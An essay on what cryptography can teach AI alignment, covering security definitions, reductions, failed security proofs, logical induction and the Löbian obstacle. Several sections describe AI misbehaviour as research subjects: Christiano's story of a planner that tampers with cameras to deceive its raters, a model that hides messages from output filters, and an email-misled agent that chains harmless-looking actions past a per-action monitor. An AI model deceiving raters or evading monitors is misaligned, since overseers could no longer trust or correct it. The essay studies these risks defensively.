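Checking this directly would require considering every fact about every possible message. An equivalent definition uses a two-message game like the hiding game for commitments. A challenger gives the adversary the public key, the adversary chooses two messages of equal length, and the challenger picks one at random and returns its encryption. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can tell which message was encrypted with probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

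The two definitions are equivalent. If an eavesdropper could learn some fact about a message from its ciphertext, they could win the game by choosing two messages that differ in that fact. Conversely, anyone who wins the game has learned a fact about the encrypted message.

The adversary can be any efficient program, so a proof about this game covers attacks that the designer did not think of.

### How a reduction works

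Goldwasser and Micali also gave a scheme that meets their definition. As in Blum's coin toss, Bob publishes a number n that is the product of two secret primes. He also publishes a number y that has Jacobi symbol +1 but is not a square modulo n. To send a bit b, Alice picks a random r and sends

c = y^b × r² modulo n.

Alice encrypts a 0 as a random square modulo n, and a 1 as a random non-square with Jacobi symbol +1. If n = 21 and y = 20, she sends 1, 4 or 16 for a 0, and 5, 17 or 20 for a 1. Bob knows the factors are 3 and 7, so he divides the number he receives by 3. A remainder of 1 means the number is a square, and a remainder of 2 means it is a non-square. When n is large, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two kinds of number apart without the factors.

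Now suppose some adversary wins the game 51% of the time. Someone who wants to know whether a number z with symbol +1 is a square modulo n could use that adversary to find out:

1. Multiply z by a random square and give the adversary the result as y.
2. Encrypt a random bit with this y and ask the adversary to guess the bit.
3. Repeat this many times and count the correct guesses.

If z is not a square, the adversary sees a genuine key and a genuine ciphertext, so it guesses the bit correctly 51% of the time. If z is a square, then y is too, and the ciphertext is a random square whichever bit was encrypted, so the adversary can't do better than 50%. After 90,000 rounds, the number of correct guesses distinguishes the two cases with about one error in 700.

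This argument is a reduction. It shows that an efficient attack on the scheme would give an efficient way to recognise squares, which mathematicians have not found despite studying the problem for a long time. People can therefore rely on the new scheme as much as they rely on the difficulty of the old problem, although the reduction doesn't prove that no attack exists.

The scheme fails a stricter version of the game, in which the adversary may ask Bob to decrypt any ciphertext except the one she has to identify. She can multiply that ciphertext by a random square to get a new ciphertext of the same bit, then ask Bob to decrypt the new one, so she always wins. The protocol for chicken needs a scheme that lets ciphertexts be changed in this way, because Bob has to refresh Alice's ciphertext without reading it. Whether this property is a flaw depends on what the adversary can ask for, so the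 definition has to specify that.

### Telling stories about how an AI system fails

Paul Christiano, who also worked on FairBot, used this history in 2021 to defend his approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He starts with a method of training an AI system and looks for a plausible story in which the system strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes the method and starts again. The story doesn't have to be likely, because he wants a method that works in the worst case.

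In his first story, an AI system learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each action it could take. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video they rate highest. If the system models the world better than the raters do, it may find a plan that tampers with the cameras so that they show a pleasant but false scene. The raters can then give that plan the highest rating, because the false scene can look better than anything the system could really achieve.

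One remedy is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they have missed. But the system may know things that the assistants can't find out, such as which program is running on a computer out of the cameras' view. Another remedy is to look for a model of the world that people can understand and that still predicts the videos. As a counterexample, Christiano imagined a model described entirely in terms of atoms, which would let people predict every video without learning whether anyone had tampered with the cameras. He later noticed that this was impossible as he had described it, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. A version with a less detailed simulation avoided this problem, so the method still needed work.

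Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He expected the case for safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find such a story, rather than on a proof. He compared this work with the early days of modern cryptography, when people described how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security. The people who invented zero-knowledge proofs also worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them.

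The comparison also shows how far Christiano's method is from the later stage of cryptography. A training method is like a cipher that nobody has yet broken if nobody can think of a way for it to fail. One reader pointed out that safety requires that there be no failure, which is more than nobody being able to describe one. Christiano replied that the difference would matter only once researchers had a method that survived every failure story they could think of, which he considered a long way off. They would then look for an argument that no such story is possible. Another critic objected that this approach assumes that finding a faithful definition of the problem is not the hard part.

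A definition of failure as precise as the one in the two-message game would have to say exactly when the adversary has won. This is easy in the game, because the challenger knows which message it encrypted. In the camera story, the raters see only the videos, so they can't tell whether the plan has failed. A definition could still refer to a fact the raters can't see, but it would have to say which parts of the system's model represent the room, which represent the picture, and how the two are related when the cameras work properly. A researcher can specify all this when writing a small simulated world. It is much harder when the system has learned its own model, whose parts may not correspond to rooms or pictures at all.

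### The argument over security proofs

A reader of Christiano's post said the analogy with cryptography had made them much more pessimistic about alignment, and asked why it hadn't done the same to him. The reader also asked whether he would want "alignment proofs", similar to security proofs, before an AI system could become superintelligent, and what he would do if such proofs were infeasible or if nobody could be confident in their definitions and assumptions.

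Christiano replied that, in his experience, theorists can easily describe attacks that a security proof leaves out, and that these attacks succeed in practice mostly because people don't prioritize preventing them. He expected that someone with his background could easily find a gap in almost any system that people call provably secure. As a test he suggested SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and guessed that people already knew of an important weakness in its proof. He acknowledged that he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where an analysis had failed in subtle and surprising ways.

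He also doubted the analogy because cryptographers face adversaries who already exist, while alignment seemed to him to be more about not creating an adversary. Before deploying a system whose failure would be catastrophic, he would still want proofs of whichever properties can be proved. He would combine those proofs with experiments, including some that deliberately make the training worse while keeping the conditions that the safety argument relies on.

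*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) collects many cases relevant to his first answer. One concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In 2001, Hugo Krawczyk proved that its method of combining encryption with a check against tampering was secure. His proof left out padding, the extra bytes that fill up the last block of a message. Two years later, other researchers used the padding to recover parts of encrypted messages. They sent altered ciphertexts, timed how long the recipient took to reject each one, and used the timing to work out whether the padding or the tampering check had failed.

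The designers of the next version removed most of the difference in timing and judged the rest too small to exploit. In 2011, Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved that version secure, assuming that a rejection doesn't reveal its cause, and warned that the proof might not apply otherwise. In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson attacked that version by measuring the remaining difference.

This episode supports Christiano's view, since Paterson helped to name the gap and then to exploit it. But the designers also knew about the gap and misjudged how much it mattered.

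The history of Bluetooth pairing supports him less. Two devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009, Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure. In 2018, Biham and Neumann broke it by intercepting the points and changing both y-coordinates to 0. The six-digit number doesn't depend on the y-coordinates, so the displays still matched. In many implementations, a device that receives such a point computes a key of zero if its own secret number is even. Both secret numbers are even a quarter of the time, and the attacker then knows the key.

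Lindell's proof treated each point as a single abstract object and assumed that the displayed number depended on all of it. Anyone who compared the proof with the specification line by line could have seen the difference, yet no one exploited it for nine years, in a technology whose annual shipments equal about half the world's population. A theorist might have found the gap quickly if asked, but we can't tell from the record.

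In a third case, the definition left out a kind of harm. The standard definition of a secure signature scheme, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge a signature. Suppose players in an online lottery sign the numbers they choose, and Alice's number wins. With some schemes that meet the definition, Bob can create a new pair of keys under which Alice's signature also counts as his. He can then claim her prize without forging anything. Koblitz and Menezes explain that nobody in 1984 foresaw online lotteries, and nobody had a reason to claim another person's handwritten signature as their own. In 2015, researchers found an attack of this kind on a draft procedure of Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that identify websites. The attack would have let someone obtain a valid certificate for any site, but the designers fixed the procedure before anyone used it.

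A proof can even encourage designers to remove a protection. When Krawczyk redesigned a protocol for agreeing on keys, he left out a check that earlier designers had included to stop a known attack. He did so because his proof didn't seem to need the check. The proof contained mistakes, and the attack worked against some versions of the new protocol.

These cases suggest that Christiano's first answer is more plausible for gaps in models of what an attacker can do than for gaps in definitions of harm. Theorists knew that timing could leak secrets, even when they left it out of their models, but they didn't know that someone would want to claim another person's signature until the internet gave people a reason. A general-purpose agent will also have uses that its designers didn't foresee, so definitions of its failure are likely to leave out some harms.

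The cases also show why the reader's question matters even if theorists can name most gaps. The designers of TLS were able to repair the protocol after each attack, and in 2018 they replaced the troublesome mode of encryption. But Christiano wants to rule out a system that resists correction, and if one were built, there might be no second chance to fix it.

His second answer is harder to test, because people carried out all these attacks. Random transmission errors would almost never have changed both y-coordinates to 0 and left everything else intact, so the gap in Bluetooth was harmless until somebody looked for it. If nothing in an AI system searches for gaps, most gaps in its specification may be harmless too. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* nevertheless recommends thinking much as people do in computer security, because a system smarter than its designers may find ways to pursue its goal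 that they didn't foresee. The planner in the camera story has no hostile aim, but its search for a video that people will rate highly leads it to the difference between the ratings and reality, just as an attacker's search would.

Designers can choose what such a planner searches for, which gives them an advantage over cryptographers, who can't choose what their attackers want. But designers who rely on this advantage have to show that training produced the search they chose, and that also requires a precise definition.

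### Whether proofs are worth having anyway

Cryptographers disagree about how much their proofs are worth. Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to the security of real systems and frequently leads to misleading papers. Others in the field rejected this as a misunderstanding of theoretical research. In their 2019 survey, Koblitz and Menezes still prefer the word "argument" to "proof", but they agree that proofs are useful. A proof rules out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the remaining categories and on the assumptions. When a designer can't complete a proof, the obstacle sometimes points to an attack.

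People have asked the same question about AI. *a brief case for theorems* responds to a sceptic who could think of no field of security, from burglar alarms to nuclear launch codes, in which proving theorems helps much. It answers that designers of highly secure computer systems do use proofs to verify them, and that proofs also guide the design of the rules blockchains use to reach agreement.

### Security games for AI systems

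Villa and colleagues have tried to write cryptographic definitions for AI systems. In their framework, a system has a learning phase, which turns data into a model, and an inference phase, in which the model turns a prompt and a context into a result. The context is whatever the application adds to the user's prompt, such as the developer's instructions or the text of an email. A rule φ determines whether a result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless, for a given prompt and context.

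A system is "p-complete" if it gives an acceptable result with probability at least p, whichever efficient program chooses the prompt and context, as long as that program has no access to the model. In the security game, the adversary may have further powers, which the definition lists: it may see the model, change the training data, add to the context, or query the model before choosing a prompt. It wins if the result is unacceptable. Its advantage is

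Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p),

and the system is ε-secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage greater than ε. If p is 0.95 and an adversary who has seen the model can cause an unacceptable result 20% of the time, its advantage is 0.15. A further rule disregards trivial wins, such as training the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

Subtracting 1 − p makes sense for measuring how much harm the adversary's extra powers do, but it would count a system that fails half the time as perfectly secure if those powers couldn't make it worse. In the two-message game, the baseline is harmless because an adversary who guesses right half the time has learned nothing. Here, baseline failures are real failures, so a low ε is little assurance that the system works unless p is also high.

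Villa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write φ as a program. The choice of φ also depends on who is judging, and a developer or government could choose one that accepts false statements. The framework therefore has a place for a definition of acceptable behaviour but does not supply one.

The framework does reveal conflicts between goals. In one standard privacy game, a model is trained on a dataset that contains one of two possible items, and the adversary has to tell from the model which item it was. Villa and colleagues show that a system secure in this sense can't learn to distinguish cats from dogs. This is because the labels in a training set can be changed one at a time until every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". If each change makes only a negligible difference to the model, so do all the changes together, which means the model has learned nothing from the labels.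 This argument depends on the cryptographic standard of "negligible". A weaker standard, which allows each item a small but noticeable influence, can let the model learn from the whole dataset while revealing little about any single item.

Villa and colleagues also prove that designers can divide the problem between a "creative" system that proposes a result and a "boring" filter that accepts or rejects it. If each is complete and secure for its own part of φ, the combination is complete and secure for the whole. This works only if φ accepts an empty answer whenever the filter is right to reject. Otherwise, one could pair a system whose answers are always helpful but harmful with a perfect filter, and the pair would never answer anything.

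Quanta Magazine (2025) reported a mathematical argument that filters on language models can never make them completely safe. Villa and colleagues discuss an impossibility theorem for filters that inspect a model's output. In its proof, a malicious model hides a message in harmless-looking text. The standard of harm can recognise the message, but the filter can't without solving a hard computational problem. Villa and colleagues reply that such a model would violate their completeness condition. This protects their own theorem, but someone who receives a model from a stranger doesn't know whether it meets the condition.

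The framework is more immediately useful for comparing systems that restrict what an AI agent may do. Conseca, for example, writes a security policy for each task from trusted information and checks every action the agent proposes. Villa and colleagues point out that an agent misled by a malicious email could anticipate the policy and propose a series of actions that each look harmless but together do damage. Conseca's designers acknowledge that it checks single actions, not sequences. As with TLS and Bluetooth, writing down exactly what the check covers makes the gap visible.

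The framework does not yet have a counterpart to the problem of recognising squares. Its main theorem derives the security of a combined system from the security of its parts, but gives no independent reason to believe that any part is secure. Koblitz and Menezes report a similar warning about cryptography from Goldwasser and Yael Kalai, that researchers who accept any convenient assumption may end up assuming that the scheme itself is secure. Newly invented assumptions have often failed. In one case, attackers took 5 minutes and 30 minutes to recover keys that were supposed to withstand about 2^80 steps of computation.

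*Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), seeks proofs of what AI systems can hide, reveal or prove about their behaviour, including proofs that some kinds of oversight are impossible.

### What an adversary model for an agent would have to specify

Koblitz and Menezes require a security definition to state the adversary's goal, how the adversary interacts with the protocol, and how much it can compute. The table lists all three for the two-message game, alongside what they might be for the planner in Christiano's camera story.

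| Detail to specify | Two-message game | Planner that people train with rated videos |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches for a failure | An outsider | Outsiders, other agents, or the planner's own search |
| What the searcher knows | The public key and one ciphertext | The raters' habits, and perhaps when they are checking |
| What it can do | Choose two messages and name one | Anything the planner can do, including to the cameras |
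| How much it can compute | Any efficient amount | Possibly more than the raters and their assistants |
| What counts as a win | Naming the right message | Making the cameras show something that isn't there |
| What chance of success is tolerable | Negligibly more than 1/2 | A small chance over every copy and every use |

The list of possible actions is especially hard to complete. Cryptographers can describe an attacker's powers as a short list of permitted messages and requests, but attackers have exploited timing, power consumption and error messages that weren't on the list. An embedded agent has no fixed set of channels, so the model would need either a physical barrier that limits the agent's possible actions or a proof that holds for actions nobody has listed.

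The tolerable chance of failure depends on how many agents there are. Koblitz and Menezes note that the classic definitions considered a single user, but an attacker who succeeds against one user with probability ε may succeed against at least one of n users with probability close to nε. If the chance is one in a million for each of 100,000 users, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 10%. Copies of one agent, unlike separate users, share the same weaknesses, so an input that makes one copy fail may make all of them fail. A definition would therefore have to limit how many copies can fail together as well as how often any one fails.

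The winning condition matters most, because the other details refer to it. Goldwasser and Micali started with a single hidden bit, and later cryptographers gave the adversary more powers. Theorists of agents could similarly start with a failure that a program can recognise, such as a payment the agent's owner did not authorise. They could then prove which searches cannot cause it before they try to define deception.

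## Computational limits as the common ground

Cryptographers define security against efficient adversaries, whose computing time is limited. Classical decision theory puts no such limit on an agent, although every real agent has one. Some people who think about agents see a concern with limited computation as most of what cryptography and agent foundations have in common.

### Planning as working backwards

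Thane Ruthenis, who works on agent foundations, argued in *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors* (2023) that perceiving and planning are the same kind of task. Someone reading a news article works back from the text to the events it describes, and then to their causes. Someone with a goal works back from the desired result to what would cause it, until they reach something they can do. In both cases the agent has to invert the process by which causes produce effects, and Ruthenis remarked that such inverse problems tend to be difficult.

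The commenter RogerDearnaley replied that cryptographers rely on this difficulty, choosing functions that most agents cannot feasibly invert but that an agent with a particular secret can. He doubted that there was "a great deal that cryptography can teach agent fundamentals", but he thought that a valid theory of agents should connect neatly to the basics of cryptography. Ruthenis answered that he had mainly been thinking of cryptography when he wrote the remark.

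A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to invert on typical inputs. Formally, if x is a random input of n bits, then for every efficient program A,

Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)] ≤ ν(n),

where ν is again a negligible function. The program doesn't have to recover x itself, since any input with the same output will do. Multiplication of large primes is probably one-way, as Blum's coin toss assumes.

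A trapdoor function is a one-way function that becomes easy to invert with a secret, which its designer creates along with the function. Squaring modulo Blum's number n is an example, with the two prime factors of n as the secret. Suppose a door opens when someone types a number whose square, modulo n, is c. Alice and Bob both know n, c and how the lock works, but only Bob knows the factors. If n is 77 and c is 23, Bob divides 23 by 7 and by 11, which leaves remainders of 2 and 1. He then finds a square root for each remainder. For 7 he can use 4, because 4² = 16 leaves 2 when divided by 7, and for 11 he can use 1. The number below 77 that leaves 4 when divided by 7 and 1 when divided by 11 is 67. He types 67, and the door opens, because 67² = 4,489 leaves 23 when divided by 77.

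Bob can do the same when n has hundreds of digits, but for Alice the task is then as hard as factoring n. She can predict what the door will do for any number she might type, so her model of it is as good as Bob's. They also want the same thing, but only Bob can make a plan to get it.

### Hard cases and typical cases

In his reply, Ruthenis suggested that inverting the world's processes can be an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve all the others. Another reader objected that researchers don't believe the problems used in cryptography are NP-complete. A proof that they are would collapse the "polynomial hierarchy", a sequence of ever harder classes of problems, which most researchers expect never to end.

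Factoring illustrates the objection. Suppose the question is whether n has a prime factor smaller than k. A list of n's prime factors proves the answer, whether it is yes or no. If this question were NP-complete, every question in NP would have short proofs of "no" as well as "yes". For example, every unsolvable puzzle would have a short proof that it has no solution. Most researchers doubt that such proofs always exist.

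Ruthenis's suggestion is still correct for some functions, but a function isn't useful for cryptography just because inverting it is NP-complete. Suppose someone has a list of conditions on 100 switches, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off". They set the switches at random, check whether the setting meets every condition, and give an agent the list and the answer. To invert this function, the agent has to find a setting that gives the same answer. When the answer is "yes", this is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

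Yet the agent will almost always succeed by trying 1,000 random settings. If very few settings meet the conditions, the original setting probably didn't either, so the answer was probably "no" and nearly any setting matches it. Hard cases exist, but a random setting produces them so rarely that, whatever the list, the agent fails less than once in 2,500 times on average.

NP-completeness is about the hardest cases of a problem. Cryptographers need typical cases to be hard too, which is called average-case hardness, because they choose keys at random and every user's key has to be safe. RogerDearnaley said that he too cared only about the average case, though an agent needs typical cases to be easy. He added that an agent seldom needs an exact inverse. An approximate inverse may be enough if the agent can watch its progress and correct its course.

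Correction doesn't help with the lock, because a near miss gives Alice no sign that she is close. Her target is 23. Typing 66 gives 44 and typing 68 gives 4, even though each is one away from the right number. RogerDearnaley grouped well-designed cryptosystems with chaotic systems that have run for a long time, which are also hard to invert even approximately. He observed that animals survive in a world that contains both kinds of problem by avoiding situations where they would have to do the impossible.

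How often an agent meets the hard kind of problem depends partly on which other agents are around. Problems that are easy to state, have a definite answer and give no partial credit seldom occur in nature, but other agents create them on purpose, as passwords, locks and encrypted messages. An agent that recognises one should get the key from someone who has it or do without, rather than spend time searching for it. This lesson from cryptography is useful for a theory of agents, but it applies to only a small part of what an agent has to plan for.

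Even this depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist. If they do, then P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. Whether P ≠ NP is also an open question. The reverse may not hold, because even if P ≠ NP, every easily computed function could still be easy to invert on typical inputs.

### Tests that an agent can afford

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program G that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that looks random. "Looks random" has an exact meaning. For every efficient test D, which reads a string and outputs 0 or 1,

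|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1]| ≤ ν(n),

where s is a random seed of n bits and r is a truly random string as long as the output of G.

A program that writes the seed twice fails this definition, because a test can compare the two halves of the string and output 1 if they match. The halves always match for this program, but for a random string they match with probability 1/2^n.

No generator could pass every test if tests had unlimited time. If a generator G turns a 256-bit seed into a 1,000-bit string, it can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1000 possible strings. A test that ran G on every seed would recognise nearly every random string as one that G cannot produce, but it would take about 2^256 steps, which no physical computer could perform.

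Cryptographers call two sources of data indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. For an agent with limited resources, the two are the same for every practical purpose. Semantic security is an example of indistinguishability.

One-way functions are enough to build pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator is itself one-way, because anyone who could recover seeds could recognise its output. A generator that Blum designed with Lenore Blum and Michael Shub uses the same squaring as his coin toss. It starts from a secret number and repeatedly squares it modulo n, outputting 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. With n = 77 and a starting value of 9, the results are 4, 16, 25 and 9, so the output is 0, 0, 1, 1 and then repeats. When n is large, repetition typically takes far too long to matter, and anyone who could efficiently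 guess the next bit noticeably more than half the time could also factor n.

### The odds on a bit that is already fixed

Suppose Bob picks a random 256-bit seed, runs a generator that Alice knows, and shows her the first 999 bits of a 1,000-bit output. What probability should she give to the last bit being 1?

In one sense Alice already has all the information she needs. The chance that any other seed would give the same 999 bits is roughly 2^−743 for a good generator, so those bits almost certainly determine the seed, and the seed determines the last bit. If she had unlimited computing power, she would try every seed, find the right one and give the last bit a probability of 0 or 1.

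With the computing power she has, the best answer is 1/2. Suppose she had an efficient method that guessed the last bit correctly 51% of the time. She could test any string by applying the method to the first 999 bits and checking whether the guess matches the last one. The guess would match 51% of the time for strings from Bob's generator and 50% of the time for random strings, so the generator would not meet its definition.

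Her probability also matters if she acts on it. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so lower scores are better. If Alice always gives 1/2, her score is 0.25. If she always gives 0.7, her score is 0.3² half the time and 0.7² the other half, which averages 0.29. The average score of any efficient method is 0.25 plus the average squared distance of its probabilities from 1/2, to within a negligible amount.

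This argument justifies a method that Alice applies to randomly chosen seeds. It doesn't show that 1/2 is the only sensible number for one particular string, because some trivial program prints the right bit for that string, though Alice can't know which. The argument would fail if Bob had chosen a seed she could guess, such as his birthday followed by zeros.

### Uncertainty about what follows from what one knows

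Alice's remaining uncertainty is logical. She has all the observations she needs, but not the time to work out what they imply. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program is known. Someone may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and they haven't worked that out. They can resolve the second doubt just by thinking, but to resolve the first they have to look at the coin.

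Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the second kind of doubt. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that the digit is a 7, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as a slow deductive process proves theorems. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so at a probability of 50%, anyone may buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The algorithm is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

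If the market paid out only when somebody proved a statement, its prices would be probabilities of provability. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this. Logical induction values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that respects basic logic and agrees with the theorems proved so far. The prices of a statement and its negation therefore add up to 1, as probabilities should, even when neither has a proof.

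The requirement that no efficient trader can win resembles the requirement that no efficient test can distinguish a generator's output from random bits. Both definitions rule out every efficient opponent, and proofs show that any failure would let some efficient opponent succeed. Suppose, for example, that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and that no proof covers all its inputs at once. If the day-n price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the program to finish, and collect at least 5 cents of profit, repeating this forever. The same argument works for any threshold below $1, so the day-n price must approach $1 as n grows, even though the program finishes running on input n long after day n.

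### Two definitions of pseudorandomness

Logical inductors also learn to price statements by how often they are true when there is no other pattern to find. Let the nth statement be "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7", where the Ackermann function Ack grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if these statements are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 10 cents.

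They call a sequence of statements pseudorandom with frequency p if every allowed way of picking out statements gives the same long-run proportion of true ones. A way of picking assigns a weight w_i between 0 and 1 to the ith statement, with weights that add up to infinity. The requirement is that

(sum of the weights of the true statements up to n) / (sum of all the weights up to n)

approaches p as n grows. The allowed weights are those that an efficient program can compute, with continuous use of the market's own prices. This matters for the proof. If the price stayed too high on infinitely many days, a trader could pick out those days and sell. Only a tenth of the shares would turn out to be worth anything, so the trader would profit in the long run.

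Assigning 10% to a digit of π has the same justification as Alice's 1/2, which is that nobody with her resources could do systematically better. The cryptographic definition of this standard averages over random seeds. π has no seed, so Garrabrant and colleagues replace that average with a frequency along one fixed, infinite sequence.

They also allow different tests. A cryptographic test may examine the whole string at once, whereas a way of picking statements may have to choose the next one long before anyone has settled the last. Suppose a single late digit of π decides each block of statements, and each block is ten times as long as the one before. A cryptographic test would quickly detect that neighbouring answers are nearly always equal. A reasoner that can't settle any of them in time can't use this pattern, so 50% remains a reasonable probability for each. If a billion in a row turn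 out to be true, the reasoner will look badly miscalibrated, although it had no way to do better. The proportion of true statements in this sequence never converges, so the basic definition excludes it. Garrabrant and colleagues cover it with a broader definition that considers only ways of picking that spread out their choices while answers are pending.

The cryptographic guarantee is much more useful in practice than the theorem about π. For a hash commitment with particular settings, the earlier bounds give a number for the adversary's chance of success. The theorem describes only what happens in the limit, with no bound on how many days the prices might be wrong first. Both results depend on unproved assumptions about computational difficulty. For example, nobody has shown that late digits of π are hard to predict.

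Cryptography can supply logical inductors with hard statements. Such a statement specifies a pseudorandom generator's output and makes a claim about the seed that produced it. Anyone can write one down quickly, and it is either true or false, but finding out which means inverting a one-way function. A statement that specifies the seed instead, such as "The last bit of the generator's output on this seed is 1", is easy to settle because a trader can run the generator.

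### Forecasts of events that happen once

Similar questions arise about events outside mathematics. A hospital's program may give a patient a 30% chance of surviving five years, but the patient will either survive or not, and nobody can observe a 30% chance in a single person. In 2021, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a standard for such forecasts called outcome indistinguishability. To apply it, one simulates outcomes from the program's forecasts, so that a patient with a 30% forecast survives in 30% of the simulations. The forecasts are good relative to a chosen set of tests if none of those tests can distinguish the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

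The tests can have four levels of access. At the first level, a test sees only the patient's data and outcome. At the second, it also sees the forecast for that patient. At the third, it can also request forecasts for other patients, and at the fourth, it can read the program's code. More access makes the standard harder to meet. The second-level standard is closely related to a stricter form of calibration, which requires, for example, that about 30% of the patients with a forecast of 30% survive, both overall and within each of many overlapping groups.

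Alice's problem shows that two forecasters can meet this standard and still disagree widely. If Alice forecasts 1/2 for the last bit of every string, no efficient test that sees the string, the forecast and the outcome can tell her imaginary outcomes from the real ones. Bob, who knows the seeds, forecasts 0 or 1 and is always right, so his forecasts also pass, even though they differ from Alice's by 1/2 on every string. An agent choosing whom to rely on therefore needs to know more than whether a forecaster passes the tests, because Bob's forecasts are far more useful than Alice's.

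The amount of information in data also depends on the observer. In standard information theory, a fixed program cannot create information, so the 1,000 bits that Alice studies contain at most the 256 bits of the seed. But to her they look like 1,000 independent coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) proposes measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing time. It separates the structure that such an observer can learn from what the observer can only treat as noise, and it classes the output of a pseudorandom generator almost entirely as noise. This is closer to what a theory of agents needs, because an agent has to know the limits of what it can learn as well as what lies within them.

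### Choosing a model and a goal

Cryptographers want almost everything about a ciphertext to be unpredictable, so they have little reason to study how an agent should handle a partly predictable world. The embedded agent that Demski and Garrabrant describe is smaller than its world, so its model must leave nearly everything out. A hardness result can identify some things that are not worth modelling, such as the contents of a securely encrypted message, but it does not show which features of the rest of the world to keep. Ruthenis regards a theory of such approximations as the last major missing piece of agent foundations, and he looks for it in research on natural abstractions, the idea that the world's structure favours certain ways of summarising it.

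Hardness has even less to do with goals. In the example of the door, cryptography explains why Alice can't open it, but not whether she should want to. Later in the exchange, Ruthenis asked how to make an AI system care about people's preferences once it understands them. RogerDearnaley proposed giving the system a fixed place for its goal and filling it with whatever people turn out to want, which the system would keep learning about. Ruthenis had also asked how to find the right parts of a learned model of the world, and RogerDearnaley thought comparing it with the concepts in a language model would usually be enough. They disagreed about how hard this is, but a one-way function wouldn't help either of them.

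Logical induction comes closer to a theory of good reasoning, but Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently and makes no decisions, even about what to think about next. Cryptographic definitions don't help an agent choose what to think about either, because they treat any polynomial amount of computation as feasible. An agent that has to act by tonight needs to know whether a calculation will take an hour or a year, and whether the answer would change what it does.

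## Trust in successors and in more capable agents

An agent that has no time to work out its best move may be able to hand the choice to a more capable agent, such as a faster program or an improved version of itself. Agent theorists ask when it should do so, given that it cannot work out in advance what the more capable agent will choose. People who think cryptography does not address the problem of trust between agents mostly have this question in mind.

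### Relying on choices that one cannot foresee

An amateur who asks a grandmaster to finish her chess game can be confident of winning without being able to name the next move. Similarly, an agent cannot predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent has to reason about its successor more abstractly, which they call Vingean reflection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) presented their paper as one of six that explain the institute's research agenda.

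The usual model of rational choice doesn't fit the Vingean principle. An agent that maximises expected utility considers each way the world might be, works out what an action would lead to, and averages the results. If the action is to start a successor, the outcome depends on everything the successor does, so the agent would have to work out the successor's actions too.

Fallenstein and Soares review research on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They think it unlikely that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they consider proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available. A proof can cover actions that nobody has listed, so if a successor takes only actions it has proved safe, its maker might hope to prove that all of them will be safe.

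### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that this hope fails in the most natural case. Suppose Emmy, the embedded agent, takes an action only if a formal system T, such as Peano arithmetic, proves that the action is safe. She wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same system.

1. Emmy can read the successor's program, so she can prove in T that it will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
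2. Before she starts the successor, she needs a proof in T that whatever it does will be safe.
3. The obvious way to get one is to prove, for every b, that if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular b only if it already proves that b is safe.

Emmy would therefore have to prove beforehand that every action open to the successor is safe, which is the work she wanted to hand over. The proof is impossible if any of those actions is dangerous.

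This problem arises even if the successor is no smarter than Emmy, such as an exact copy of her or Emmy herself tomorrow. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that a purely logical person who builds an AI system would face the same problem.

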